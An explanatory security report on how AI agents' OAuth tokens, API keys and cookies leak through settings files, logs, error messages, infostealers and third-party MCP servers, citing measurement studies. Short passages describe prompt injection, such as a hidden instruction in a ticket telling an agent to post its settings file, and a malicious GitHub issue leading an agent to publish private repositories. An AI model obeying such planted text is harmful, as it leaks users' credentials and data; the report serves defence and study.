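# How OAuth tokens are stolen from AI agents

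## What an OAuth token is and where an agent keeps copies of it

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. The program instead receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with its requests. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files or sending email, use these tokens to work on people's accounts. Anyone who copies a token can usually do what the agent could do with it, from another computer, and the account's owner may not notice.

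Before OAuth, a user who wanted a printing service to fetch pictures from a photo site had to give it the photo site's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The printing service had to store the password, usually in readable form, and could access the whole account. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other program that used it. An OAuth token permits only certain actions for a limited time, and the photo site can cancel it without affecting other programs.

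### A coding agent files a ticket

A developer might want a coding agent to file tickets in the team's issue tracker. The software company Linear sells such a tracker, and its *OAuth 2.0 authentication* describes the sign-in in enough detail to serve as the example.

The agent first opens the developer's browser at the tracker's authorization page. The web address includes the agent's client ID (a public name), the address the browser should return to, and the scopes, which are the actions the agent requests permission for. To file tickets, the agent needs the scope `issues:create`, which also lets it update issues and add attachments to them. Linear adds the scope `read` to every token, so even an agent that only files tickets gets a token that can read the user's account.

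The developer signs in to the tracker, with a password and perhaps a second factor such as a code from a phone, and approves the request on a consent page. The agent never receives the password. The tracker then sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once. The agent sends this code directly to the tracker and gets the tokens in reply. Exchanging the code this way keeps the access token out of the browser, where other software might read it.

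Another safeguard, PKCE, prevents someone who intercepts only the code from using it. Before the sign-in, the agent generates a random string and sends the tracker only a hash of it, a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly reverse. When the agent later exchanges the code for tokens, it must also send the original string. Attackers can abuse the sign-in in other ways, but most of the thefts in the following sections happen after it, once the tokens exist.

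The tracker's reply contains an access token and a refresh token. The agent includes the access token in every request, as `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token. Linear's access tokens are valid for 24 hours. After that, the tracker returns an error, and the agent sends the refresh token to get a new pair. Each refresh token lasts 30 days from issue, so an agent that renews at least every 30 days can go on filing tickets for years without asking the developer again.

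That persistence is deliberate, because an agent may work on a task for hours or days while its user is away. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the main standard for connecting agents to tools, expects that agents may make such long-running access more common.

### Why a copy works as well as the original

The access token in this example is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The user entered the password and second factor once, on the consent page. When a request arrives later, the tracker checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and broad enough for the action. A service may add other checks, such as one on the network address, but the bearer scheme itself does not require a thief to sign in.

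Changing the password may not help either. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the internet standards body IETF, lets each service decide whether a password change cancels refresh tokens. The thief's actions may also be hard to spot afterwards. By default, Linear records actions taken with a token as the work of the user who approved it, though it recommends that agents act under the application's name.

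A stolen refresh token usually matters more than a stolen access token. A thief who steals an access token for Linear can use it for at most 24 hours. With the refresh token, the thief can get a new access token and a new refresh token, and can keep doing so until someone revokes the access. The refresh token also covers everything the user allowed the program to do, while a service may limit a particular access token to less.

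Depending on where it runs, an agent may need a second secret to renew its access. Hardt distinguishes confidential clients, such as a web service on a guarded server, from public clients, such as a program on the user's own device. A confidential client proves its identity with a client secret at each renewal, so a thief needs that secret as well as the refresh token. A program on a laptop cannot keep a client secret, because anyone who has the program can extract it. Linear therefore lets a program that signed in with PKCE renew with just the refresh token and the client ID, which is public. A thief who steals the refresh token from an agent on a laptop thus needs no other secret.

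The IETF guidance requires one of two protections for public clients. One is the sender-constrained token, which works only with a private key that the program holds. The other is rotation, which Linear uses, where every renewal replaces the refresh token and retires the old one. If the agent and a thief both renew from the same token, the second to do so presents a retired one. The service cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it revokes the access and the developer has to sign in again. Rotation reveals the theft only if both of them renew, so if the agent sits unused for three weeks, the theft can go undetected for that time. Linear also accepts a retired refresh token for 30 minutes after its replacement, so that a program that lost the reply can recover, and a thief could presumably use the same 30 minutes.

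Refresh tokens turn up in fewer places than access tokens, because a program sends them only to the authorization server, the part of the service that issues tokens. Access tokens are sent with every request to the part that handles tickets.

### API keys and cookies

Linear also accepts a personal API key at the same address. The user creates the key on a settings page and pastes it into a script, with no consent page or renewal. API keys often have no expiry date, so a copy in a two-year-old backup may still give access to the account. The code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab offer a similar secret called a personal access token, which the user also creates by hand and which often lasts a long time. Despite its name, it does not come from the sign-in that the developer went through above.

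A session cookie is the string that a website leaves in the browser after a sign-in. Like an OAuth token, it works for whoever holds it, but it gives access to the whole signed-in session rather than to a list of permitted actions. Agents that operate a web browser also hold cookies. An infostealer is malware that copies whatever saved passwords, cookies and tokens it finds on a computer. Many studies also count all credentials together, and a count of leaked API keys is a poor guide to how often OAuth tokens leak.

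### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents reach services like the tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs the conversation with the model and handles the user's consent. The host contains one client per connection, and each client communicates with exactly one MCP server, the program that offers tools such as "create a ticket". The full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only what it needs for its task.

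A local server runs on the user's own machine, where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the host reaches it over the network. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the sign-in rules, a remote server that requires authorization should use the OAuth flow, and the client must send the access token with every request. A local server should instead take its credentials "from the environment", which in practice means environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

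If the tracker's own company runs the remote server, the agent's token may be the only one involved. If an outside developer runs it, there are two tokens, because the Model Context Protocol rules forbid a server from accepting tokens meant for another service or passing them along. The agent gets a token for the developer's server, and that server signs in to the tracker separately and keeps a second token, called the upstream token. The upstream token gives access to the tracker, and the user has no copy of it and no say in how the server stores it.

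*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in 81 (68%) of the 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test from end to end. They had to exclude most of the 2,428 OAuth servers because these were behind company access controls or did not let new clients register automatically, so the 68% is a rough guide to remote servers in general.

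### How many agent tools use OAuth

Few open-source MCP servers use OAuth yet. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report for the security company Astrix, found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. It also found that 79% of API keys were passed through environment variables. Skverer traces the reliance on static credentials to the protocol's first sample servers, almost all of which used long-lived secrets.

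These figures are less certain than they look. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model classify their README files, the introductory pages that developers write for users, without anyone examining the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers, although *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) repeats them for all 5,205. The model could not name the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. If those servers split the same way as the others, OAuth's share would rise to about 12%. The sample also leans towards popular projects, and Astrix sells tools for managing credentials. Even so, static secrets outnumber OAuth by six to one among the servers the model could classify, so the model would have to have misclassified a great many of them for OAuth to be more common.

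Zhou and colleagues probed 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a static token or key. These figures differ from Skverer's but don't contradict them, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues recorded what a server requires from the agent that connects to it, while Skverer recorded which secrets a server needs in order to work, many of which give access to the service behind it. A single server can require OAuth from the agent and still keep a never-expiring key for the tracker.

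### Where the copies of one token end up

The coding agent has to save its tokens, or the developer would need to sign in after every restart. Some programs use the operating system's credential store, which can restrict who reads an entry. Others write the tokens to a plain settings file, which any program running under the developer's account can normally read. Backup and synchronisation software can copy the file elsewhere, and if the developer commits it to a shared code repository by mistake, everyone with access to the repository can read the tokens. The Model Context Protocol rules require clients to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage but don't specify what kind of store to use.

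With a local server, the token passes from the file into an environment variable. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that most MCP servers get their credentials through environment variables or command-line arguments, often from a settings file that the host manages. The firm saw this in the official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database. The server process can read its environment variables, and the programs it starts inherit them unless someone removes them. On Linux, other programs run by the same user can usually read them too.

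The program needs the token in plain text in its memory to build the request, however well it protected the file. An administrator of the machine can read that memory, and so can a debugging tool running under the same user account if the system permits it. If the program crashes, the system may also save a dump of its memory to disk, which leaves another copy of the token there.

Logs can also hold copies of the token. Developers often have a program log its requests so that they can find faults later, and a careless log includes the `Authorization` line. Jones and Hardt warned in 2012 against putting tokens into web addresses because of the "high likelihood" that software would log them, and the MCP rules now prohibit the practice. Anyone who can open the log file can read it, and so can the staff of any outside service that collects it. In many companies, that is a much larger group than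 the people who may see passwords.

Error messages can also expose a token, even if no one chose to record it. When a request to the tracker fails, some software includes the request, with its token, in the error message. The developer sees this message on the screen, and if an MCP server returns it as the result of a tool call, the model receives it too.

At that point the token is in the model's context, the text the model works from. It can also get there when the agent opens a settings file while looking for a bug, or runs a script that prints its environment variables, because agent software often passes a program's standard output to the model. If the model runs in the cloud, the host sends the context to the company that operates it. The model can repeat the token in an answer, in a file it writes or in a request to a different server. The rule that servers should not see the whole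 conversation gives little protection here, because the model can copy text from one server's reply into a request to another.

Many hosts save conversations so that users can resume them. A saved transcript contains whatever was in the context, including any tokens, and programs running under the user's account can generally read it, just as they can read the settings file. Users may also send the transcript to other people, for example with a bug report.

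The other two copies are outside the developer's machine. A third-party server receives the agent's token with each request and may also hold the upstream token, and its operator can read both. A vendor that runs agents or connections in the cloud keeps credentials in a database, often for many customers. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* gives the example of Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. A customer who connects it to another company's product supplies a password, an API key, or a client ID and secret, which Microsoft stores on its servers. Authorised staff and systems at the vendor can reach such a database, and so can an intruder who gains their access.

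How long a stolen copy stays dangerous depends on the type of credential. A Linear access token in last month's log no longer works. An old refresh token in a transcript normally doesn't work either, if the agent has since renewed its tokens and the half-hour grace period is over. An API key in the same transcript works until someone cancels it.

### Who might read them

Much of the evidence concerns code on the same machine, such as an infostealer or a malicious software package that the developer installed. This code runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read settings files, transcripts and often environment variables. Ganesan points out that the agent's subprocesses have the same access, and that the agent's safeguards don't monitor what they do.

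An attacker can steal a token without access to the machine by writing content that the agent reads. In this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) attributes this to the fact that retrieved data and commands reach the model in the same form, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. If customers can file tickets in the developer's tracker, any customer can write text that the coding agent will read. Instructions hidden in a ticket might tell the agent to open the settings file and post its contents in a reply.

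An attacker can use prompt injection to misuse an agent's token without stealing it. In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to use its own token to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker never had a copy of the token. This kind of misuse ends when the agent stops, but an attacker who has copied a token can keep using it elsewhere.

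An attacker may run a server that the agent connects to, or take over a legitimate one after the user has approved it. Either way, the agent sends the attacker its access token for that server as part of normal operation, and the attacker also controls any upstream token. An intruder at a vendor can take many customers' tokens from one database without touching the developer's laptop or the agent's conversation.

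## Inspections of installed tools: tokens stored in readable files

The copies of a token on a user's disk are the easiest to study, because a researcher only has to install a program, sign in and look at the files it creates. Trail of Bits did this with several MCP tools in April 2025. On a Mac, Claude Desktop kept its MCP server settings, along with any API keys the user had entered, in a plain text file. The file's permissions allowed every account on the machine to read it. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved their conversation logs with the same permissions.

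Those logs can contain credentials because some users type them into the chat. Superargs, a program that wraps other MCP servers, relies on users giving the model a key, which the model then passes to the server. A community-built server for the design service Figma also accepted its token through the chat, then saved it in the home directory using a function that by default lets every account read and write the new file. Most systems withhold write permission from other accounts, but where they don't, someone else on the machine could replace the token with one for their own Figma account. The user would then save confidential designs to that account. An attacker who can edit an agent's settings may also be able to route its traffic through their own server.

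These findings mostly concern API keys and personal access tokens rather than OAuth tokens. The file permissions also make the risk from other accounts on the computer look larger than it is. To open a file, an account must be able to enter the folders above it, and macOS normally blocks other accounts from the user's Library folder, where Claude Desktop keeps its settings. (The Cursor logs were outside that folder.) This restriction doesn't stop malware running under the user's own account, which Trail of Bits puts first among the ways to steal these files.

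### What the programs do now

Thirteen months later, Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) covered 14 AI tools on Windows, macOS and Linux. Claude Desktop still kept its MCP settings in plain text, often with the same permissions Trail of Bits had seen. Netwrix also lists readable conversation logs for Cursor, but it describes no new test and may be repeating Trail of Bits. It found little public documentation on how Windsurf stores credentials, and it did not cover Superargs or the Figma server. Between the two reports, Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, looked for a way to make Claude Desktop's settings file refer to a secret in a protected store, found none, and wrote a script to do it.

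Agents that sign in through OAuth often save the tokens in the same kind of file. The table below shows where Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and three other programs save them by default. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users control through messaging apps. The details come from Netwrix and the two companies' documentation, including Anthropic's on the macOS Keychain and OpenAI's *Authentication* on Codex.

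| Program | What it saves | Default storage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | OAuth tokens for the Claude account and for remote MCP servers | Keychain on macOS; plain text file on Linux and Windows |
| Codex | Sign-in to the OpenAI account | Plain text file |
| Codex | OAuth tokens for MCP servers | The operating system's credential store if available, otherwise a plain text file |
| GitHub Copilot, command-line version | GitHub OAuth token | The operating system's credential store; plain text file on Linux systems without one |
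| ChatGPT desktop app | Session tokens | The operating system's credential store |
| OpenClaw | OAuth tokens and API keys for model providers | Plain text file |

SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* examines one of these files, the credentials file of Claude Code 2.1.257 on Linux, after sign-ins to several remote MCP servers. Only the file's owner could read it, as Anthropic's documentation describes, but it held the servers' access tokens in plain text. Anyone who reads the file can access all of those services. Settings files with pasted keys have the same weakness, and Netwrix's example of one contains credentials for GitHub, Azure DevOps, Slack and a production database.

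According to Netwrix, the access token for the Claude account lasts about an hour and the refresh token much longer, though Anthropic rotates refresh tokens. Claude Code can also create an OAuth token for unattended build systems. This token lasts a year, so a thief who finds it doesn't need to renew it.

Netwrix also describes how a thief might use a stolen token to control the developer's computer. Claude Code lets users steer a session on their own machine from a phone or browser. According to Netwrix, a thief with the user's tokens could join an active session and give it instructions, which the agent would carry out on the developer's machine. If the developer had switched off the agent's permission prompts, it would do so without asking for approval. Netwrix presents this as a scenario and doesn't report trying it.

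Tools still store tokens in plain text files partly because credential stores are awkward to use on unattended machines. A store usually unlocks when someone logs in, and nobody logs in to a build server. OpenAI therefore tells customers to switch Codex from the credential store to a file before running it on such a machine with a ChatGPT sign-in. On a Mac, Claude Code falls back to a plain text file when the Keychain is unavailable, according to SecretSpec.

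Because of such fallbacks, users can't know where a token is stored from the product's name alone. Netwrix lists GitHub's command-line tool as keeping its OAuth token in plain text, while Oliveira and Fiser praise the same tool for using the system's protected store by default. Both can be right, since the tool keeps the token in a plain-text file in older versions and on machines without a protected store.

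### What each kind of storage stops

A plain text file has no protection of its own, and neither does a backup of it. File permissions limit which accounts can open it. Linux and macOS keep separate permissions for a file's owner and for everyone else, and they check which account a program runs under when it tries to open the file. The file permissions Claude Code sets on Linux prevent a colleague with a separate account on a shared server from reading the tokens.

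An infostealer that the developer starts by mistake runs under the developer's account. It can read the token file just as Claude Code can, because the operating system checks only the account a program runs under. Commands run by the agent can read the file too. OpenClaw hides secrets when an agent requests OpenClaw's configuration through the proper command, but Netwrix points out that an agent with file access can open the file that contains them.

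File permissions can also fail to carry over from one system to another. Many developers run Linux programs on Windows through Microsoft's WSL, which gives those programs access to the Windows disk. By default, Windows files, including the one that holds Claude Code's tokens, appear there as readable and writable by every user. Netwrix rates this a critical risk. It matters most where several Linux accounts share one installation, since a program running under the developer's own account could read the file anyway.

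A credential store keeps the token encrypted and releases it on request after the user logs in. The main examples are Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows and the keyring programs on Linux. Someone who copies the disk or a backup gets only encrypted data and needs the user's login secret to open it.

The operating system determines whether such a store also stops malware running under the same account. On macOS, a Keychain entry can list the programs allowed to read it, and the system prompts the user when any other program tries to. Windows Credential Manager and the usual Linux keyrings generally release an entry to any program running under the logged-in account.

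This difference explains two statements that seem to conflict. A comment in the Codex code, in OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, says that only Codex can read its keyring entries unless the user grants access. That describes a well-configured Mac. Netwrix writes that any program with the user's permissions can fetch a key from the store, which is closer to what happens on Windows and Linux.

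Even on a Mac, other programs can get the secret if the list of permitted programs contains a general-purpose system utility instead of the agent, because they can run that utility. Malware can also show a fake prompt asking the user for the password.

Some programs encrypt the file themselves, but the protection depends on where they store the key. The code editor VS Code keeps its extensions' secrets, including Copilot's tokens, in an encrypted database and stores the key in the operating system's credential store. A thief who copies only the database can't read it. But VS Code doesn't isolate extensions from one another, so a malicious extension can fetch the key and decrypt the secrets of all the others. If a program leaves the key in the same folder as the database, an infostealer can take both. Rubín argues in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, an analysis for the security company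 Gen Digital, that developers therefore need to state which threat their encryption is meant to stop.

The command-line tool gcx, made by the monitoring company Grafana Labs, stores credentials more carefully. According to Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage*, the tool's settings file contains only a reference to an entry in the credential store. The reference is tied to the file's original location, so a developer who accidentally publishes the file doesn't expose the credential. Malware on the developer's computer could still request it from the store, subject to the limits above.

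The strongest protection is a sender-constrained token whose private key stays inside a security chip. The chip signs the program's requests, so the program never has access to the key. Ganesan proposes this for agents and ranks key storage in four levels. The lowest three, from weakest to strongest, are keys in ordinary software, keys in a system store without hardware isolation, and keys in a dedicated chip. The highest level also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine.

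Malware under the user's account can't copy a key out of the chip, but it can use the chip to sign something while it runs on the same computer. In Ganesan's design, a separate program controls the chip and signs only for processes it started. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on systems that can't reliably trace which process started which, and no full implementation exists yet. The service also has to support tokens bound to a key. With an ordinary bearer token, a chip can only help encrypt the stored copy.

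### Secrets in settings files on public GitHub

A token in a settings file can leave the computer without malware. Claude Code reads a project's MCP settings from a file that developers are meant to share with their team through the code repository. If someone writes a token directly into that file, deleting the line later doesn't help much, since the repository's history keeps the old version.

Setup guides often recommend storing secrets in readable files. Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 of them (48%) recommend putting secrets in a `.env` file, a plain text list of environment variables. The study counted recommendations and didn't observe what users do, although Netwrix cites it as evidence that almost half of MCP servers store credentials in plain text. The alternative described in the study, writing the secret into the settings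 file, also stores it in plain text, so the share that relies on plain text may well be higher than 48%.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scanned public code on GitHub and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files (*The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 2026). It confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid.

Most of the valid secrets were API keys and database logins, not OAuth tokens. Google API keys made up 19.2%, connection strings for PostgreSQL databases 14%, and keys for three search and web-reading services (Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search) another 34%.

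Some OAuth tokens may be among the remaining third, but the survey would miss most of them even if they leaked often. Programs that sign in through OAuth usually save the tokens in a separate file in the home directory, as Claude Code does on Linux, and developers have no reason to share that file. If someone publishes an access token, it usually expires within hours or days, so it fails a later test even though a thief could have used it at first. Testing a refresh token would mean exchanging it for a new one, which could sign the real user out.

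The secrets outside the 8.8% may also be harmful, because GitGuardian can test only the types for which it has an automatic check. Across all its data, it has no such check for 46% of critical secrets. Static secrets can also stay valid for years. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

### Infostealers that collect agents' files

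Infostealers have long collected browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and during 2026 researchers found several that also look for agents' files. Rubín examined the lists of files that different infostealer families collect and found that Amatera takes data from the coding agents Cline and Continue, and Remus takes it from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. Over three months, Gen Digital's software detected these two families on the Windows computers of tens of thousands of customers. The software presumably blocked the malware in many of these cases, so the number of thefts is unknown. Rubín also found a macOS family, Djinn, that collects data from six agents, including Claude and Codex.

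Such a list is easy to extend because many infostealers download their collection rules from the operator, who can add an agent's folder without changing the malware. The new rule also applies to computers that are already infected. It works across computers because every installation of a program saves its files in the same place. eSecurity Planet's *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* reports that an infostealer took OpenClaw's configuration files without exploiting a software flaw, because the files were unprotected. Another infostealer is sold with a module for taking such files. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* lists eight targets for the module, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

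An infostealer can collect an agent's files without getting its OAuth tokens. The security company Symantec found new versions of the Aoki infostealer in October 2026, and *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) lists what they take. The list includes tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. It also includes Claude Code's MCP settings file, which may contain pasted keys, and two Codex configuration files, but not the separate files where Claude Code and Codex save their OAuth sign-ins. Aoki's developers are still extending the malware, so later versions may take those files too.

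SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) analysed stolen data from 2025 that included accounts at AI companies. Over 98% of the roughly 704,000 infected machines ran Windows, so few victims would have had the macOS Keychain. On Windows, Claude Code and Codex both store their own sign-in credentials in a plain text file by default. The stolen data consisted of account credentials, so it doesn't show how many victims used an agent.

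The cloud security company Wiz examined secrets from infected machines, and IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports the results. Credentials for Amazon's cloud made up 46% of the secrets. OAuth tokens, GitHub App tokens and personal access tokens together made up about 10%, so OAuth tokens alone probably made up less. The figures don't separate agents' tokens from those of other programs.

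### The August 2026 dump

Criminals sell data stolen by infostealers in bundles, with one folder for each infected machine, and give some bundles away to attract customers. Okta analysed a free bundle that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It held 7 GB of data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries.

Okta searched the bundle for JSON web tokens, among other things. A JSON web token is a signed piece of text that contains its holder's identity and usually an expiry time, so a server can check it without a database lookup. Many websites give the browser one after a user signs in, and some OAuth access tokens have the same format. The bundle contained 44,791 distinct JSON web tokens, and Okta judged that 555 of them (1.2%) were probably for signing in to AI services. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

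On the day of the release, 1,843 tokens, plain and encrypted together, had not expired. Okta doesn't make clear which tokens it checked. The unexpired share was about half if it checked only the 555 and the encrypted ones, and about 4% if it checked all 44,791. An unexpired token may still not work, because the user may have signed out or the service may accept it only from certain network addresses. Okta also points out that some companies watch for such bundles and lock the affected accounts.

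Most of these tokens came from browsers. The encrypted OpenAI tokens, for example, come from a software library that websites use for sign-ins. Okta counted browser cookies separately and found Anthropic sign-in cookies on 404 machines, about 7% of the total. Of the 561 different Anthropic cookies, 164 had not expired.

Okta concludes that a majority of the machines held "AI-related session tokens", but that majority depends on counting Google's cookies, which were on 4,144 machines. Google uses the same sign-in for all its services, so someone with a Google cookie may never have used its AI products.

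The bundle shows that infostealers take sign-ins for AI services from ordinary computers and that some haven't expired when criminals pass them around. It doesn't show how often infostealers take an agent's OAuth tokens, because Okta doesn't count these separately or report how many of the machines had an agent installed. Okta's search for JSON web tokens would also have missed many of them, since some OAuth tokens, such as those of Claude Code and GitHub, have a different format. In the one infection that Okta describes in detail, the victim had downloaded a doctored copy of a computer game and was infected with Remus. By Rubín's account, Remus collects files from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode, so the bundle could contain agent tokens that Okta didn't count.

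Okta also found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. Arntz (2026) reports in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* that Anthropic has warned that thieves were using stolen session cookies to run up usage on Claude accounts. Those were also browser sessions, which browser makers have begun to tie to a single device, but that doesn't protect a token in an agent's own file. Rubín advises that, after an infection, people use a clean device to end their AI sessions and replace the credentials in their MCP settings, because changing only a browser password may leave the stolen tokens working.

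## Code studies: tokens written to server logs and error messages

Tokens usually get into logs and error messages by accident, unlike the credentials in the files that infostealers collect, which are stored there on purpose. Many MCP servers are open source, so researchers can search the code of thousands of them for places where a token could leak this way, without running any of the servers. They can't tell from the code whether a server has actually logged a token.

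### From a request to a central log

Suppose the MCP server that files the developer's tickets sometimes fails, and its author wants to see what it sends to the tracker. The author adds a line of code that logs all the headers, the named values sent with each request, which is quicker than picking out the harmless ones. The `Authorization` header contains the token, so every request now writes a copy of the token to the log.

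The logging library may print the entry on the console and add it to a file on disk. Many companies collect these files from every machine in a central store that staff can search. The store may keep entries for months, and support staff and contractors who have no access to the server itself may be able to read them. *MCP authentication token theft via headers*, a security vendor's advisory, gives an invented example in which an administrator of the log service Datadog finds a token in the logs and uses it to open a developer's database.

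The log contains the agent's token for the server if the server logs the requests it receives, and the upstream token for the tracker if it logs the requests it sends. Both are normally short-lived access tokens, so an old log is of little use to a thief, but someone who can keep reading the log sees each new token soon after the agent renews it.

A server's author can cause this kind of leak without writing the code that logs the token. The server mcp-grafana, which connects agents to the monitoring software Grafana, passed its debug option on to the library that makes its requests. With that option on, the library logged every outgoing request in full. The security company Aikido (2026) reports that the logs contained the bearer token of a Grafana service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. This was not an OAuth token, but the same code would also have logged an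 OAuth token. Version 0.15.1 fixed the problem.

### From a failed request to the model

When a request fails, the library that sent it usually raises an exception, an object that describes what went wrong. The description may include the request's web address, its headers or the program's settings. Many server developers return this text to the agent because a model can try another name if it is told that a project doesn't exist. The client passes the text to the host, which adds it to the model's context along with any token it contains, even though nobody wrote code to send the token there.

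Meta Ads MCP, a server that lets agents manage advertising accounts at Meta, exposed its operator's access token in error messages. The server put the token in the web address of each request to Meta, and if Meta returned an error, the server copied the full address into its reply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48039* (2026) summarises the flaw, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-413* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, traces it through the code.

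Because of another flaw, the server accepted network requests that had no credentials and carried them out with the operator's own token, which it took from an environment variable. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore use its tools and, after a failed call, read the token in the reply. OSV rates the vulnerability 9.1 out of 10.

OSV's demonstration used a fake token, so Meta rejected the request. A call exposes a working token only if it fails for some other reason, such as a wrong account number. OSV describes the exposed credential as long-lived, so a thief could keep using it directly with Meta.

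OSV recommends that the server refuse requests without credentials and either remove the token from error messages or send it to Meta in a header. It lists 1.0.109 as the first fixed version. The server needed both changes, because if it had only refused requests without credentials, a legitimate agent would still have received the token after every failed call. The Model Context Protocol bans tokens in web addresses, but this didn't prevent the leak because the ban covers the agent's requests to the server, not the server's requests to Meta.

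### Tracing a token through 10,655 servers

In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for both kinds of leak in the code of 10,655 MCP servers. They collected the servers from GitHub and seven public directories, and the sample includes code in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java and Go.

Their tool uses taint analysis, which follows a value through a program without running it. The analysis starts at a source, a place where a secret enters the program, such as the line that reads a token from an environment variable. It marks the token there and extends the mark when the program copies the token to another variable, passes it to a function, or stores it inside a larger object. A sink is a place where data leaves the program's control, such as a logging call or the result of a tool call. If marked data reaches a sink, the tool reports the path.

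One server in the study stored its token in a field called `_api_token`, inserted it into the `Authorization` line of a list called `headers`, and wrote all of `headers` to the debug log. A search for logging lines that contain a token's name would miss this one, which contains only `headers`, but taint analysis can trace the token from the field to the log. The token is logged only when debug logging is on, and it may then appear on the console, in local files and in a central log store. The token may have been a fixed API key rather than an OAuth token, since many services accept API keys in the same header.

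The tool relies on CodeQL, a program that turns source code into a database, so that the researchers could apply similar rules to all five languages. They wrote six rules:

| What the rule looks for | Servers |
|---|---|
| A secret written directly into the code | 293 |
| Personal information, such as an email address, printed or logged | 628 |
| A credential, such as a token or password, printed or logged | 1,110 |
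| Code that reads a sensitive file, such as a `.env` file | 18 |
| Contents of a sensitive file sent to an outside recipient or returned by a tool | 10 |
| Another sensitive value sent to an outside recipient or returned by a tool | 43 |

Such rules can flag harmless variables because of their names, especially in AI software, where "token" also means a piece of text that a model processes. The tool therefore ignores variables such as `tokens_used`. It also ignores expressions such as `len(secret)`, which gives only the secret's length. But Yan and colleagues list Python's `str(...)` among the ignored expressions, and `str` returns text unchanged. The tool would apparently miss a line that logs `str(token)`, which writes out the entire token.

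In total, the tool flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4% of the sample. The counts for individual rules add up to more than this because a server can match several rules. The share of flagged servers was above 10% in every language and highest in Java, at 19.1%, followed by Python at 15.4%. Among the directories, the share ranged from 8.8% for Glama AI to about 18% for the protocol's own site.

### What the 12.4% includes

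Of the 1,317 flagged servers, 1,110 (10.4% of the sample) matched the rule for printed or logged credentials. The other 207 matched only other rules, such as the one for personal information. Some of these may have been flagged just because their code contains a secret, which is a serious mistake in public code but a different one from logging it.

The 1,110 also include API keys and passwords, and Yan and colleagues don't count OAuth tokens separately. Most of the logged credentials are probably static secrets, because few open-source MCP servers use OAuth.

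Yan and colleagues put most emphasis on secrets that reach the model through tool results and error messages, but most of their figures are about logs. The two rules for data that leaves the server matched 43 and 10 servers, at most 0.5% of the sample. Those rules cover ordinary web requests as well as tool results, so the number of servers that could pass a credential to a model may be even lower.

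One of the study's examples is doubtful for this reason. A server reads an API key for Brave's search service from its environment and sends it in a header of its web requests. Yan and colleagues count this as a leak because the key leaves the machine. But customers have to send a search service their key, and a header is a normal place to put it. It would be a leak if the server sent the key to someone else, or if another program logged the request on the way.

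Most MCP servers have to send credentials to some service, so if the rule treated all such requests as leaks, it should have flagged thousands of servers. It matched 43. The rule evidently misses most of the cases it describes, and some of its matches are normal use, so the count is a poor measure of how often tokens reach a model.

The tool may also miss leaks through error messages because the token passes through code that the server's author didn't write. In Meta Ads MCP, the server passed the token to a library, which returned it as part of a web address. To follow the token, an analysis has to account for how the library builds that address. A similar gap may explain why the rule for sensitive files matched only 18 servers, although Oliveira and Fiser found that almost half of MCP servers recommend a `.env` file. Programs often load that file through a helper library, without a line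 that opens it by name.

### How far to trust the flags

Yan and colleagues picked 200 of the flagged servers at random and checked them by hand. They confirmed 192 as real leaks and rejected 8 as false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 4%. With a sample this size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%, which would hardly change the overall result.

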